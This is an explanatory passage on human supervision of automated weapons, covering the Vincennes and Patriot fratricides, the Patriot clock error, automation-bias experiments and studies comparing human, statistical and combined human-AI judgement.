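Fogarty, Crist and Crowe all cleared Rogers, but they disagreed about which errors mattered. Fogarty wrote that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied on the computer data alone. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted it, because Rogers heard of the descent only 20 to 30 seconds before he decided, and an aircraft could still attack from 13,000 feet. Crowe didn't think the F-14 label was critical either, since without it the track would have stayed "assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat the aircraft the same way.

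Crist's view seems more plausible. Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles but waited because his crew had detected no radar signals typical of a fighter. He fired soon after he heard the report of a descent. But the aircraft was also approaching ten miles, and he expected his defences to become less effective inside that range, so the evidence cannot separate the effect of the report from that of the distance.

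Crowe's first public account was less accurate than the crew's. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that he said the aircraft was flying at more than 500 miles per hour, diving, and outside its air corridor. Fogarty found that all three statements were wrong. The airliner was about three miles from the centre of the corridor, which was 20 miles wide.

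The investigators also put much of the blame on Iran. Crowe argued that Iranians had started the gun battle. He called it "unconscionable" to ignore the repeated American warnings about flying in the Gulf, and "especially reprehensible" to let an airliner take off and fly into a gunfight. He also considered the pilot negligent for not monitoring the emergency frequency. Fogarty was milder about the pilot, who was probably too busy with take-off and two air traffic controllers to listen. Some of the warnings went out on a military frequency, addressed to an "Iranian F-14" or an "Iranian fighter". Even those on the civilian frequency did not clearly identify the aircraft being warned.

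The ship's own conduct is more contentious. The crew of the Vincennes told the airliner by radio that the ship was in international waters, but Fogarty found that it entered Iranian territorial waters at some point in the battle. The rules allowed pursuit there only while the enemy still posed an imminent threat. Rogers said the boats kept closing on him, and Fogarty accepted this. Iran says the Americans had repeatedly provoked its forces and then shot the airliner down recklessly, and some analysts blame Rogers for being too aggressive, according to Wikipedia's *Iran Air Flight 655*.

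If these critics are right, the captain partly caused the stress that the inquiry treats as an explanation. The inquiry was also not independent. Fogarty worked on Crist's staff, and a command under Crist had issued the order to treat every track from Iran as an assumed enemy. Crist said he would have that order corrected. Brindel and Moncrief had lost their careers over the Stark, but nobody lost one over the shootdown. Crist received instructions, in a memorandum published with Fogarty's report, to withdraw the one censure he had issued.

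### Would a machine have held fire?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin later cited the Vincennes as an example of a human failing that a machine could avoid. A computer would not have misheard a range as an altitude or become frightened. But its decision would still have depended on its rule for an aircraft that keeps approaching and does not answer.

| Rule | Flight 655 | The attack on the Stark |
|---|---|---|
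| Fire at any aircraft not known to be friendly that keeps closing and ignores warnings | Fires | Fires, if the warnings go out early enough |
| The same, but spare aircraft that climb steadily and send a civilian code | Holds fire | Probably fires |
| Fire only at objects that move like missiles | Holds fire | Ignores the jet, may stop the missiles |

Crowe's reasoning resembles the rule in the top row. A machine following that rule with perfect data would have killed the same 290 people. The rule in the middle row gives the right answer in both cases, but such a rule is easy to write in hindsight. An engineer writing the rule just after the Stark inquiry could well have chosen the one in the top row, because Iranian military aircraft sometimes used civilian codes and followed airline routes, and standing orders in the Gulf described a suicide attack by a harmless-looking craft as the most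 serious threat.

Bayes' rule shows how much the estimated chance of an attack depends on reading the aircraft's altitude and code correctly. Suppose, for illustration, that the gun battle made a fighter and an airliner equally likely to be on that track, and that 90% of attackers but only 50% of airliners would ignore the warnings. Silence then raises the chance of an attack from 50% to 64%. If a steady climb with a civilian code is ten times as common among airliners as among attackers, that evidence lowers the chance from 64% to 15%. If the crew's version, a descent with a military code, is ten times as common among attackers as among airliners, it raises the chance from 64% to 95%.

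A machine that treated shooting down an airliner and losing the ship as equally bad would fire only if the probability that the aircraft was hostile exceeded 50%, so with the correct data it would not have fired on the airliner. If its designers considered losing the ship ten times as bad, it would fire above 9% and shoot down the airliner even with the correct data.

People who saw the same airliner on radar aboard the USS Sides, about 18 miles away, judged it correctly. The captain decided it was no threat because it would not pass close to his ship, it emitted no fighter radar signals, and F-14s had little ability to attack ships. Two of his crew identified it as a commercial flight and remembered reporting this, though the officer they named did not remember hearing it. Those aboard the Sides had an easier task because the aircraft was not heading for them.

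A computer could have helped the crew of the Vincennes without being given authority to fire. Aegis had the aircraft's correct altitude throughout, and a display that marked the track as climbing would have contradicted the petty officer's report that it was descending before Rogers turned the firing key.

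## The Patriot missile system in 1991 and 2003

On 25 February 1991, in the last days of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. Another 97 people were hurt, and no Patriot missile was fired at the Scud, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. Unlike on the Vincennes, where the crew had been wrong and the computers right, the error at Dhahran was in the computer. Its timing was off by about a third of a second, and the crew never got a target to approve or refuse.

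Patriot is the US Army's main mobile defence against aircraft and missiles. A battery has one radar, a control station that houses the operators and the computer, eight launchers and communications equipment. The Army designed Patriot for Europe, to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2, and expected each battery to run for only a few hours before moving to avoid detection. In the 1991 Gulf War, the batteries stayed in place, ran for days and faced Scuds flying at about Mach 5.

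### A clock that lost a third of a second

GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the Dhahran failure to the way the battery's computer kept time. A Patriot radar first searches its whole beam. When it detects an object that moves like a Scud, the computer uses the object's velocity and the time of the last detection to predict where the object will be next. The computer then processes only the echoes from a small region around that position, called the range gate. If it finds an object there, it confirms the target as a Scud. If the gate is in the wrong place, the computer discards the missile's echoes.

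The clock counted tenths of a second since the crew had last switched the computer on, so the computer had to multiply the count by 0.1 to get seconds. Binary notation can't express 0.1 exactly, just as decimal notation can't express a third. The digits go on forever (0.000110011001100...), and the computer's 24-bit registers cut them off. The computer scientist Robert Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out that the stored value was 0.1 × (1 − 2^−20), which is too small by about one part in a million. Each tick therefore lost about 0.000000095 seconds. The battery at Dhahran had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks:

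3,600,000 × 0.1 × 2^−20 ≈ 0.3433 seconds

GAO calculated how far the error would move the range gate away from the missile.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The shift after 8 hours was 20% of the gate, and at 50%, after about 20 hours, Patriot could no longer track a Scud. Those percentages imply a gate about 275 metres wide, so after 100 hours it was two and a half widths away from the missile. (The distances assume a Scud flying at 2,000 metres per second. At Mach 5, the speed GAO gives elsewhere, the shift would be about 575 metres, which is still hopeless.)

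But rounding alone can't explain the miss. As Skeel points out, the prediction depends on the time between two radar pulses, not on the time since the computer started. If two pulses are one second apart after 100 hours, and the computer converts both times with the same slightly short value of 0.1, both come out about 0.3433 seconds low. The difference between them is wrong by only a millionth of a second, in which a Scud moves about two millimetres.

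Skeel attributes the error to an incomplete repair. To cope with fast missiles, programmers had added a more accurate way of converting the time, but they did not insert it in all of the roughly half a dozen places where the program needed it. The computer was then subtracting an inaccurate time from an accurate one, so the errors no longer cancelled, and one second came out as 1.3433 seconds. GAO does not mention this, and Skeel does not name his informants, but his explanation, unlike GAO's simpler one, accounts for the size of the error.

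The Army had two weeks' warning. Israeli crews had attached data recorders to their Patriots, which American commanders had declined to do for fear that a recorder might shut the system down. On 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Alabama, which maintained the software, received Israeli data showing the 20% shift after 8 hours. Officials confirmed the problem and released corrected software on 16 February. They did not use the data to work out how long a Patriot could run before it became useless, although the calculation was simple. They assumed that nobody else ran the system for 8 hours at a stretch.

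On 21 February 1991 the Patriot Project Office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but didn't say how long that was. Users could have removed the error by switching the system off and on again, which took 60 to 90 seconds. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

Consistency, usually considered an advantage of machines, here meant that the same error grew at the same rate in every Patriot with that software. A single recording from Israel was therefore enough to predict the failure in Saudi Arabia. Crews seldom make such regular mistakes. The human error was failing to check how long a battery had been switched on.

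### How many Scuds did Patriot hit?

Dhahran was the one famous failure in what Americans at the time believed was a nearly perfect record. Ten days earlier, President George H. W. Bush had visited the factory that made Patriot and announced: "Forty-two Scuds engaged, 41 intercepted!" The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed* follows the claim downwards from there. By April 1992 the Army's estimate was that 158 Patriots had destroyed roughly 70% of their Scud targets in Saudi Arabia and 40% in Israel. Before that revision it had claimed more than 80% and 50%, according to Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?*

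A Patriot could intercept a Scud without destroying its warhead. Iraq's Scuds tended to break up as they came down, which gave a Patriot several objects to hit. The physicist Theodore Postol (1992) showed Congress video images in which a Patriot exploded close to a Scud, probably after homing on a piece of the Scud's fuel tank. The warhead flew on and detonated on the ground about 11 seconds later.

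Postol had collected press footage of roughly 30% of the engagements, and he concluded that Patriot had not destroyed any warheads. GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) reports that other experts considered his 140 television videos unreliable for counting hits and misses. Their objection was reasonable, because a Scud moves about 67 metres between frames at 30 frames a second, so a near miss and a hit can look the same. Footage of a warhead exploding on the ground is stronger evidence that Patriot failed to destroy it, but only for that engagement.

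The Army's evidence was no better. In *Operation Desert Storm*, GAO's testimony to the same subcommittee on the day Postol testified, Davis (1992) said that the project manager's assessment of Patriot's overall performance lacked support. According to *Time*, Steven Hildreth of the Congressional Research Service thought the Army's 1991 data would support a claim of only "one warhead kill". The absence of damage on the ground was weak evidence of success, because investigators had not searched every area equally well and some Scuds that no Patriot had engaged also broke up and landed as duds.

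That September, GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence of a kill, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments in it, for about 9% of the engagements. It found weaker evidence, such as radar data showing that a Patriot had come close, for another 16%. These figures describe the quality of the records, so the actual hit rate could have been 9% or several times higher. Nobody can now say what it was, but the figure of 41 out of 42 is not credible.

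### An automatic mode from another war

The Army nevertheless came home convinced. According to Hawley, self-congratulation turned into complacency, and complacency into unwarranted reliance on the automatic mode.

The Army was more careful when Patriot entered service in January 1984, and instructed units not to use the automatic mode. Patriot had the mode mainly because it was already available. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the engineers had adapted it from Safeguard, the 1970s defence against nuclear missiles, whose computer ran the battle once an operator gave it permission to start.

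Patriot works at lower altitudes, and its radar also detects jets descending to land, cruise missiles, stray echoes and sometimes interference from other radars. A friendly jet with a dead transponder, diving towards a battery on its way to the runway, illustrates the brittleness that Hawley warned of. The jet resembles a missile in its speed, direction and lack of a transponder signal. The stored rule has no category for unusual objects that need further investigation, so the computer will label the jet a missile with the same confidence as it would a real one. In a semi-automatic system the operator can at least examine unusual cases one at a time, but Patriot's automatic mode was all or nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence it.

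Even so, the Army had a reason to change its mind in 1991. Engaging a ballistic missile is too complex and too quick for a person to approve each step, so Patriot needs far more help from the computer than its semi-automatic mode provides. Hawley accepts this but objects that the Army adopted the automatic mode without preparing anyone for it. After the war, the Army cut Patriot operators' training and put less experienced people in the crews. Hawley warned of the consequences in an unpublished 1992 paper, but says the warning had no effect.

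There were other warnings. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near-fratricides in 1991. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users, describes tests in which Patriot mislabelled tracks. Engineers kept looking for technical fixes but did not fully solve the problem, and the test results never reached the training courses. Crews instead learned a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

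### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, three days into the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado at 17,938 feet as the aircraft descended towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. Both crew members died instantly.

The battery's operators were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on a radar's emissions, heading straight for them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer. The rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they did. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's inquiry, lists eight contributory factors, most of them on the American side.

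The Patriot's stored description of an anti-radiation missile was far too broad. It was based on the many types available worldwide rather than on those Iraq might have, and a Tornado beginning its descent matched it. The jet was following the published speeds and heights for its return, but nobody had considered the position of the Patriot batteries when writing that procedure.

The Tornado's IFF had also failed without its crew knowing. Ground staff had tested the encrypted mode before the engines started, and a British air defence unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had reported no fault. Yet the inquiry found no firm evidence that the jet answered any queries during the mission. The most likely cause was a loss of power to the equipment, and some power failures might not have triggered the cockpit warning. Because the crew did not know about the fault, they could not use the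 procedure for returning with a broken IFF.

Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted IFF mode, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The RAF says only that this made the accident more likely. If the power failure had disabled the aircraft's whole IFF unit, the unencrypted mode would not have worked either.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Its crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery, so they had only their own radar's view of the airspace. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that the Tornado was one of a pair and that the other jet's IFF was working. If the crew had known that two friendly aircraft were returning together, they would have had good reason to doubt the system's label.

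It is unclear how long the Patriot crew had to decide. The RAF puts it at about one minute, while Hawley's 2007 report puts it at less than 10 seconds. The Cove counts three minutes from the first classification to the destruction of the aircraft. That figure includes the missile's flight and could fit with either of the others, but the two shorter figures are hard to reconcile unless they start from different moments. The time available matters because the RAF thinks the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado on its own as the flight path changed, if the crew had held fire. But waiting could have killed the crew if the target had been a real missile.

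By the RAF's account, a person approved the shot after the computer classified the target. That person had been trained to trust the system and was relying on the computer's classification and the lack of an IFF response, which the classification had already taken into account. Human approval therefore provided very little independent check on the computer.

### The F/A-18

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted an extra check before any Patriot fired. Switching to semi-automatic mode would have weakened the defence against ballistic missiles, so they left the batteries in automatic mode and put the launchers on standby. The computer still chose targets, but no missile could launch until someone made the launcher ready.

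Later in the campaign, electromagnetic interference produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. According to Hawley, the tactical director at the battalion's command post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". He meant only to prepare, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode with a target already selected, so the first launcher to become ready fired. He either did not know or had forgotten which mode they were in.

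The missile was a PAC-3, a newer type that destroys its target by hitting it directly and switches on its own seeker for the last part of the flight. There was no ballistic missile where the computer had sent it, but its seeker detected a US Navy F/A-18 there, and the missile hit the aircraft and killed the pilot.

The standby rule was meant to add a human decision before firing, but it made that decision hard to recognise. With the launchers on standby, the system was safe as long as people did nothing, but the name of the command that released the missile did not mention firing. The precaution, introduced after the first accident, therefore contributed to the second, much as the bomber sent to check the alarm at Thule could have set it off.

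The official accounts are less definite about the cause. According to the 2007 report, Patriot misclassified the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, says there was often too little data on these incidents to determine exactly what failed. Hawley's later account, which involves a false track and the missile's seeker, explains more. If it is right, nobody in the battery was ever presented with the aircraft as a target. Hawley doubts that the crew knew for certain what they had hit.

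The Army's investigators wanted to reprimand the tactical director because they judged that he had enough information to abort the missile in flight, but Hawley calls that judgement hindsight.

In a third incident, the pilot of an American F-16 mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it. This was a human classification error. Pilots were flying over several dozen friendly missile radars, so they faced a base-rate problem too.

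### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

Patriot's role in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft and could fire on anti-radiation missiles only to protect itself. It did well against ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board reports that nine Iraqi missiles threatened areas under Patriot's protection and that the batteries engaged all nine. Enough other sensors observed eight of the engagements to count them as successes, and the ninth was a probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or casualties among coalition forces. This is much better evidence than the Army had in 1991, because it does not infer success from the absence of a crater. The missiles were also easier targets than those of 1991, because they were relatively slow and stayed in one piece.

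Around those nine missiles, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. That is more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, and it changes what counts as an accurate machine. Suppose that the computer mistakes 1 friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, so that it is right about 99.99% of them. It will still produce about four false targets:

41,000 ÷ 10,000 = 4.1

With the nine real missiles included, 31% of the targets on the screen are friendly aircraft. The error rate would have to be about 1 in 400,000 to leave only about a 10% chance of any false targets in a war of that size.

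The actual result was two friendly aircraft shot down, which sounds very different depending on what one divides it by.

| Two aircraft shot down, out of | Rate |
|---|---|
| 11 engagements by American batteries | 18% |
| 41,000 sorties | 1 in 20,500 |
| Up to 2.5 million observations (60 batteries × 41,000 sorties) | 1 in 1.2 million |

The last row is a generous upper limit, since no battery was in a position to see every flight, but the Defense Science Board also speaks of millions of possible observations. An engineer could look at that row and conclude that the system almost never fails. An operator with a target on the screen needs the first row, which says that roughly one target in five or six was a mistake. (Two events do not fix a rate very well either. If accidents of this kind happen at random, anything from about 1 in 5,700 sorties to 1 in 170,000 is compatible with two of them.)

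The 18% also combines two labels that deserved different amounts of trust. Ten engagements began with the label "ballistic missile", and the label was correct in nine. One began with "anti-radiation missile", and the target was a Tornado. The Defense Science Board's summary mentions no real anti-radiation missiles. One case is a tiny sample, but a planner could have seen the difference before the war, because Iraq had ballistic missiles and was expected to fire them, while jets came in to land near those batteries every day. A sensible rule would have required much more evidence for the "anti-radiation missile" label than for the "ballistic missile" label.

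### Software, IFF, training or command

Every investigation found several causes, but they emphasized different ones. US Central Command blamed the Tornado's transponder. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), Central Command's inquiry found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed procedures, and that nobody had been negligent. The RAF agreed about the transponder and added seven other factors.

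The Defense Science Board thought the problems with IFF went far beyond one aircraft. The encrypted mode had "performed very poorly" throughout the war, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. It was just as critical of the links between Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the radar planes. It wrote that the connections were "simply not there", although people tend to assume that such systems share their tracks, and that a battery could be very much alone. Its third complaint was that Patriot's automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft.

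Hawley quotes the Army's board of inquiry as saying that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Their training had consisted of rote drills, with little practice in judging ambiguous cases.

One way to compare these diagnoses is to ask whether the obvious remedy would have saved each aircraft.

| Remedy | Tornado | F/A-18, on Hawley's later account |
|---|---|---|
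| Narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles | Probably | No, the label was "ballistic missile" |
| Working IFF on the aircraft | Yes, according to the RAF | Probably not, the track was not an aircraft |
| Full communications with other units | Probably | Unclear, the order came from the battalion |
| Better-trained crew | Perhaps, if they had waited | Perhaps, if the director had known the mode |
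| Air Force approval for every shot | Probably | Probably |

Only the last remedy has a good chance of covering both, and the Air Force imposed it after Patriot shot down the F/A-18. No Patriot could then fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. But a ballistic missile often arrives before anybody can obtain permission, so in practice, Hawley says, the rule took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. If it had, the rule might have prevented a third fratricide but let a missile through, as happened at Dhahran.

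In the thesis *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) applies Nancy Leveson's accident model to the Tornado shootdown and argues that investigators should examine how the parts interacted instead of searching for the one that broke. This approach suits the Patriot battery, which shot down a friendly aircraft even though its computer applied its criteria correctly and its operators followed their rules. It does not suit the Tornado's IFF, which did break, and an ordinary cockpit warning light would probably have prevented the accident. The model is most useful for the F/A-18, where a safety rule, an operating mode and a routine order were harmless separately but dangerous in combination.

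Hawley's own diagnosis begins in 2004, when Major General Michael Vane, commander of the Army's air defence centre, sent an email asking how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks nobody can do this reliably. In his view, the Army had turned operators into supervisors of a machine without deciding what was left for them to do, then put inexperienced people in the key positions. He blames automation bias, but says the Army had taught it to its crews, who "did what they had been trained to do".

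Hawley's view conflicts with the simplest reading of the Defense Science Board's advice, which was to give operators more control. More control helps only if operators know enough to use it. Hawley wants longer training, built around difficult cases, and crews who stay in their jobs for years. He also calls such fratricides normal accidents, in Perrow's sense, so he does not expect even good crews to prevent all of them.

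His account deserves some suspicion because he had warned the Army in 1992 and is now reporting that he was right. A warrant officer on the investigating team told him that his old paper "predicted everything". He admits, though, that specialists like him can predict what kinds of error will occur but not how many or when. The weak point in his argument for better training is that it would not have given the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado any new information. They would still have had one radar, one wrong label and a minute or less to decide. An expert might plausibly have known that the label was unreliable near an airfield, as Petrov knew that Oko was unreliable, and waited, though that is a lot to expect of someone who believes that a missile is coming at them.

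### Repairs

The head of RAF Strike Command recommended two inexpensive changes: that controllers query every aircraft's IFF after take-off to confirm that it replies, and that engineers modify the Tornado so that every IFF failure would trigger the cockpit warning. By May 2004 the RAF was implementing both.

The US Army added more oversight to the chain of decisions leading to a launch. Instructors began to teach with incidents like those of 2003 and to show operators how to question the system's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change was the admission that Patriot is not always right.

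The Army also wrote new software, known as PDB-6. It tried out a Fire Coordination Center at battalion level, modelled on the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser, so that "two people inside a van" could no longer run an engagement alone. When the Army tested both in 2006, fratricides and the conditions that lead to them, such as lost tracks and broken network connections, were "still all-too-frequent". Hawley, who took part as an evaluator, had seen beforehand that the test crews were not reaching their training goals. The test therefore can't show whether the software was bad or the crews were unprepared, but it does show that the software alone did not solve the problem. The Army's evaluators concluded that PDB-6 demanded more of its operators than the current training standard provided. Hawley writes that the request to release it to units mostly passed over these problems.

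Ten years later he found that training was not substantially longer and that the Army still reassigned people before they became proficient. The Air Force still held the authority to approve Patriot's shots. In tests of new software, the errors of 2003 kept recurring, particularly when events departed from the script and operators met something unfamiliar.

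## Experiments on people who supervise machines

Major General Vane's 2004 question about how to keep Patriot operators vigilant was about sixty years old. In the 1940s the Royal Air Force had asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study how well radar operators sustained their attention over a long watch. His clock test, published in 1948, replaced the radar display with a single pointer that moved round a blank dial in equal steps. Every few minutes, at irregular intervals, the pointer took a double step, and the watcher had to respond whenever he saw one.

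Double steps were easy to see, but the servicemen who took the test missed more of them as the watch went on. Detections fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly until the end of the second hour. Breaks, shorter watches and telling the men how well they were doing all helped. A telephone call in the middle of the watch revived them, and amphetamines did the same for a while.

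Such a fall can have two causes. The watcher may be noticing less, or may have become more reluctant to report, because after an hour without a signal a doubtful movement is probably not one either. The false-alarm rate helps to distinguish the two. For example, a watcher might start by detecting 85% of signals with 5% false alarms and end by detecting 75%. On the bell-curve model used earlier for warning sensors, false alarms would drop to about 2% if the watcher had only become more cautious. If they stay at 5%, the watcher is noticing less. Breaks can help if the watcher is tired, but greater caution may simply be an adjustment to how rarely signals occur.

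The decline also depends on the task. In a later American experiment, 48 men watched a simulated air traffic display for two hours. Those with 16 aircraft symbols on the screen reacted more and more slowly, while those with 4 or 8 did not.

Computers don't get bored, which is a good reason to use them for monitoring. A person then has to monitor the computer, which engineers call supervisory control.

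### An aid that is usually right

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a test of whether people pay less attention when a machine is also monitoring. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target and pressed buttons when they passed points on a map or when a gauge went into the red. Half of them had an automatic aid that announced each event and which button to press.

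The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students with the aid knew that it could fail and that the map and gauges were always right, so they could have caught every mistake by glancing at the gauges.

| Events | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled properly | 82% | 94% |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 97% | 59% |
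| 6 with a wrong instruction | No instruction to follow | 35% |
| All 100 | 84% | 89% |

Missing an event because the machine did not announce it is an error of omission. Following a wrong instruction without checking it, or in spite of other evidence, is an error of commission. (Skitka's discussion gives 65% where the table has 59%, but only 59% fits her average of 2.44 misses in six and the overall score.)

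The students did better overall with the aid, getting about 11 more of the 88 ordinary events right and about six fewer of the other twelve. But if a mistake on one of the twelve is even twice as serious as a mistake on an ordinary event, the aid did more harm than good. An air defence crew could easily be in that position, because the rare track that the computer gets wrong may be an airliner or a friendly jet.

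The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%, so overrating it does not explain why they followed it. Those who said it had let them off-load responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

### Remedies that mostly failed

Skitka then tried to fix the problem by repeating the task with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs, and varying the training and the display.

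| Remedy | Unannounced events missed | Wrong instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| A second crew member | No significant change | No significant change |
| The word "Verify" beside every instruction | No significant change | No significant change |
| Telling people that they must verify | No significant change | No significant change |
| Teaching people about both kinds of error | No significant change | Fell from 3.84 to 2.59 out of 6 |

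Even the remedy that worked left students following 43% of the wrong instructions.

The failure of the second crew member is the most instructive result for anyone who designs a control room. The students missed 31% of the unannounced events on average. Two people who each miss 31% independently should both miss the same event only about 10% of the time. The pairs did not do significantly better than people working alone. Both members had the same aid, so its silence could lull both of them at once, much as a shared fault can defeat two warning sensors. (The co-pilot also had multiplication problems to solve, which cannot have helped.)

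Professional pilots make these errors too, not just students working for course credit, who have little at stake. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots on airline-type cockpit automation that they were used to. Telling some of them that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this pattern only afterwards. It may just mean that careful pilots tend both to feel accountable and to check the automation.

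The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing evidence they had expected but which was not there. Several of the Vincennes' crew had likewise misremembered the airliner's altitude.

### Why a missile designer removed the recommendation

Skitka's aid told people which button to press. In weapons control, the machine may instead rank several options, and its ranking can be wrong when the software lacks information that a person has. Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, tested this case for the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that a controller can redirect in flight. The US Navy foresaw strikes with up to 128 missiles in the air. If a new target appears, the controller has to find the missiles with enough fuel and the right warhead, then choose which one to divert from its original target.

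Sixty-four engineering students made one such decision with a computer's recommendation and one without, using a printed table of missiles and targets. The recommendation was a shaded circle beside each candidate, with darker circles marking better fits. For half the students, the briefing included intelligence that the algorithm could not use and that made its top recommendation wrong.

The circles made decisions significantly faster, but not significantly more accurate. Students with a wrong recommendation made more mistakes than those with a right one. They took no longer to decide, although one might expect them to if they had noticed the conflict and worked through it. Cummings and Guerlain say that their test does not establish cause and effect. The students with the wrong recommendation also had an extra piece of intelligence to weigh, so their problem may have been harder.

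They split the task for the next prototype. The computer would still find every missile that could reach the new target, because that is a laborious search with clear rules, but it would no longer recommend one. In support, they cite an experiment by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder on pilots dealing with in-flight icing. Pilots who received correct advice did better than pilots without an aid, and those who received wrong advice did worse. Sarter and Schroeder recommended that displays show the state of the aircraft and let the pilot choose the action, unless the advice is perfectly reliable. The "ascending" or "descending" label that Admiral Crowe wanted on Aegis screens after the Vincennes shootdown follows the same principle.

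### When a fixed rule beats an expert

In these experiments, people failed to catch a machine's mistakes, but experts working without a machine also make many mistakes. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts' forecasts of, for example, which patients would recover and which parolees would reoffend with those of simple statistical rules. In all but one of about twenty studies, the rule did at least as well as the experts. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by William Grove and colleagues, collected 136 such comparisons, mostly from medicine and psychology. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts were clearly better in 6% to 16% and the rest were roughly ties.

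Part of the advantage is consistency. A rule gives the same answer to the same case, while a person's answer also varies with mood, fatigue and the previous case. Suppose an expert in effect applies a good rule plus random noise, and the expert's judgements of the same cases, made weeks apart, correlate at 0.6. The noise then multiplies the correlation between judgement and truth by the square root of 0.6, or about 0.77. If the rule alone would correlate with the truth at 0.50, the expert's judgements would correlate at only 0.39, so a computer applying the expert's own rule would do better than the expert.

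Meehl also recognised that a formula should sometimes be overruled. It may reliably predict that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the prediction. Petrov drew on this kind of knowledge when he distrusted a new and unreliable satellite system. But people tend to find such exceptions too often, and they can lose more by overruling a good formula without reason than they gain from the real exceptions.

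Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who had long disagreed about expert intuition, agreed in 2009 that people should trust it only when the environment has stable patterns and the expert has had enough practice, with prompt feedback, to learn them. A statistical rule has similar requirements, since somebody has to fit it to past cases with known outcomes.

Some parts of combat meet these conditions. Ballistic missiles follow the same physics in every war, and a test range can supply tracks along with the right answers. Judging the intent of an unidentified aircraft's crew meets the conditions less well. Real attacks are rare, and an enemy who works out the rule used to identify attackers will change its behaviour to get round it. Feedback can also be slow or never come. The Vincennes' crew believed at first that they had shot down a fighter, and after the 1991 war the Army could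 not establish how many Scuds it had destroyed.

Officers also learn badly without good data, so the lack of it is not by itself a reason to prefer people to machines. A machine would still be more consistent, but if its rule is wrong, every copy will repeat the mistake, as the Patriot clocks did in 1991.

### Does adding a person help?

A person who notices unusual facts that a consistent machine doesn't take into account can improve on its decisions, but only by choosing well when to overrule it. Suppose a machine labels 90 of 100 tracks correctly as friend or enemy, and an officer, judging independently, gets 80 right. They will disagree on 26 tracks. If the officer overrules the machine on all of these, that corrects 8 of its errors but spoils 18 of its correct answers, and the team scores 80. To do better than the machine alone, the officer has to overrule it selectively, so that more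 errors are corrected than introduced.

People in experiments usually choose badly between their own judgement and the machine's. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 100 studies that measured people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the two alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve, the average team performed at about the 41st percentile of the better partner's scores. Combining the two helped when people alone outperformed the AI and hurt when the AI alone outperformed people.

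*AutoAnalysis* (2026) found a larger loss, of 0.35 standard deviations. It is a continually updated meta-analysis in which AI agents find the studies, extract the results and combine them with minimal human involvement. Its confidence interval, 0.18 to 0.52, overlaps heavily with the earlier estimate's, so the difference is not good evidence that teams are getting worse.

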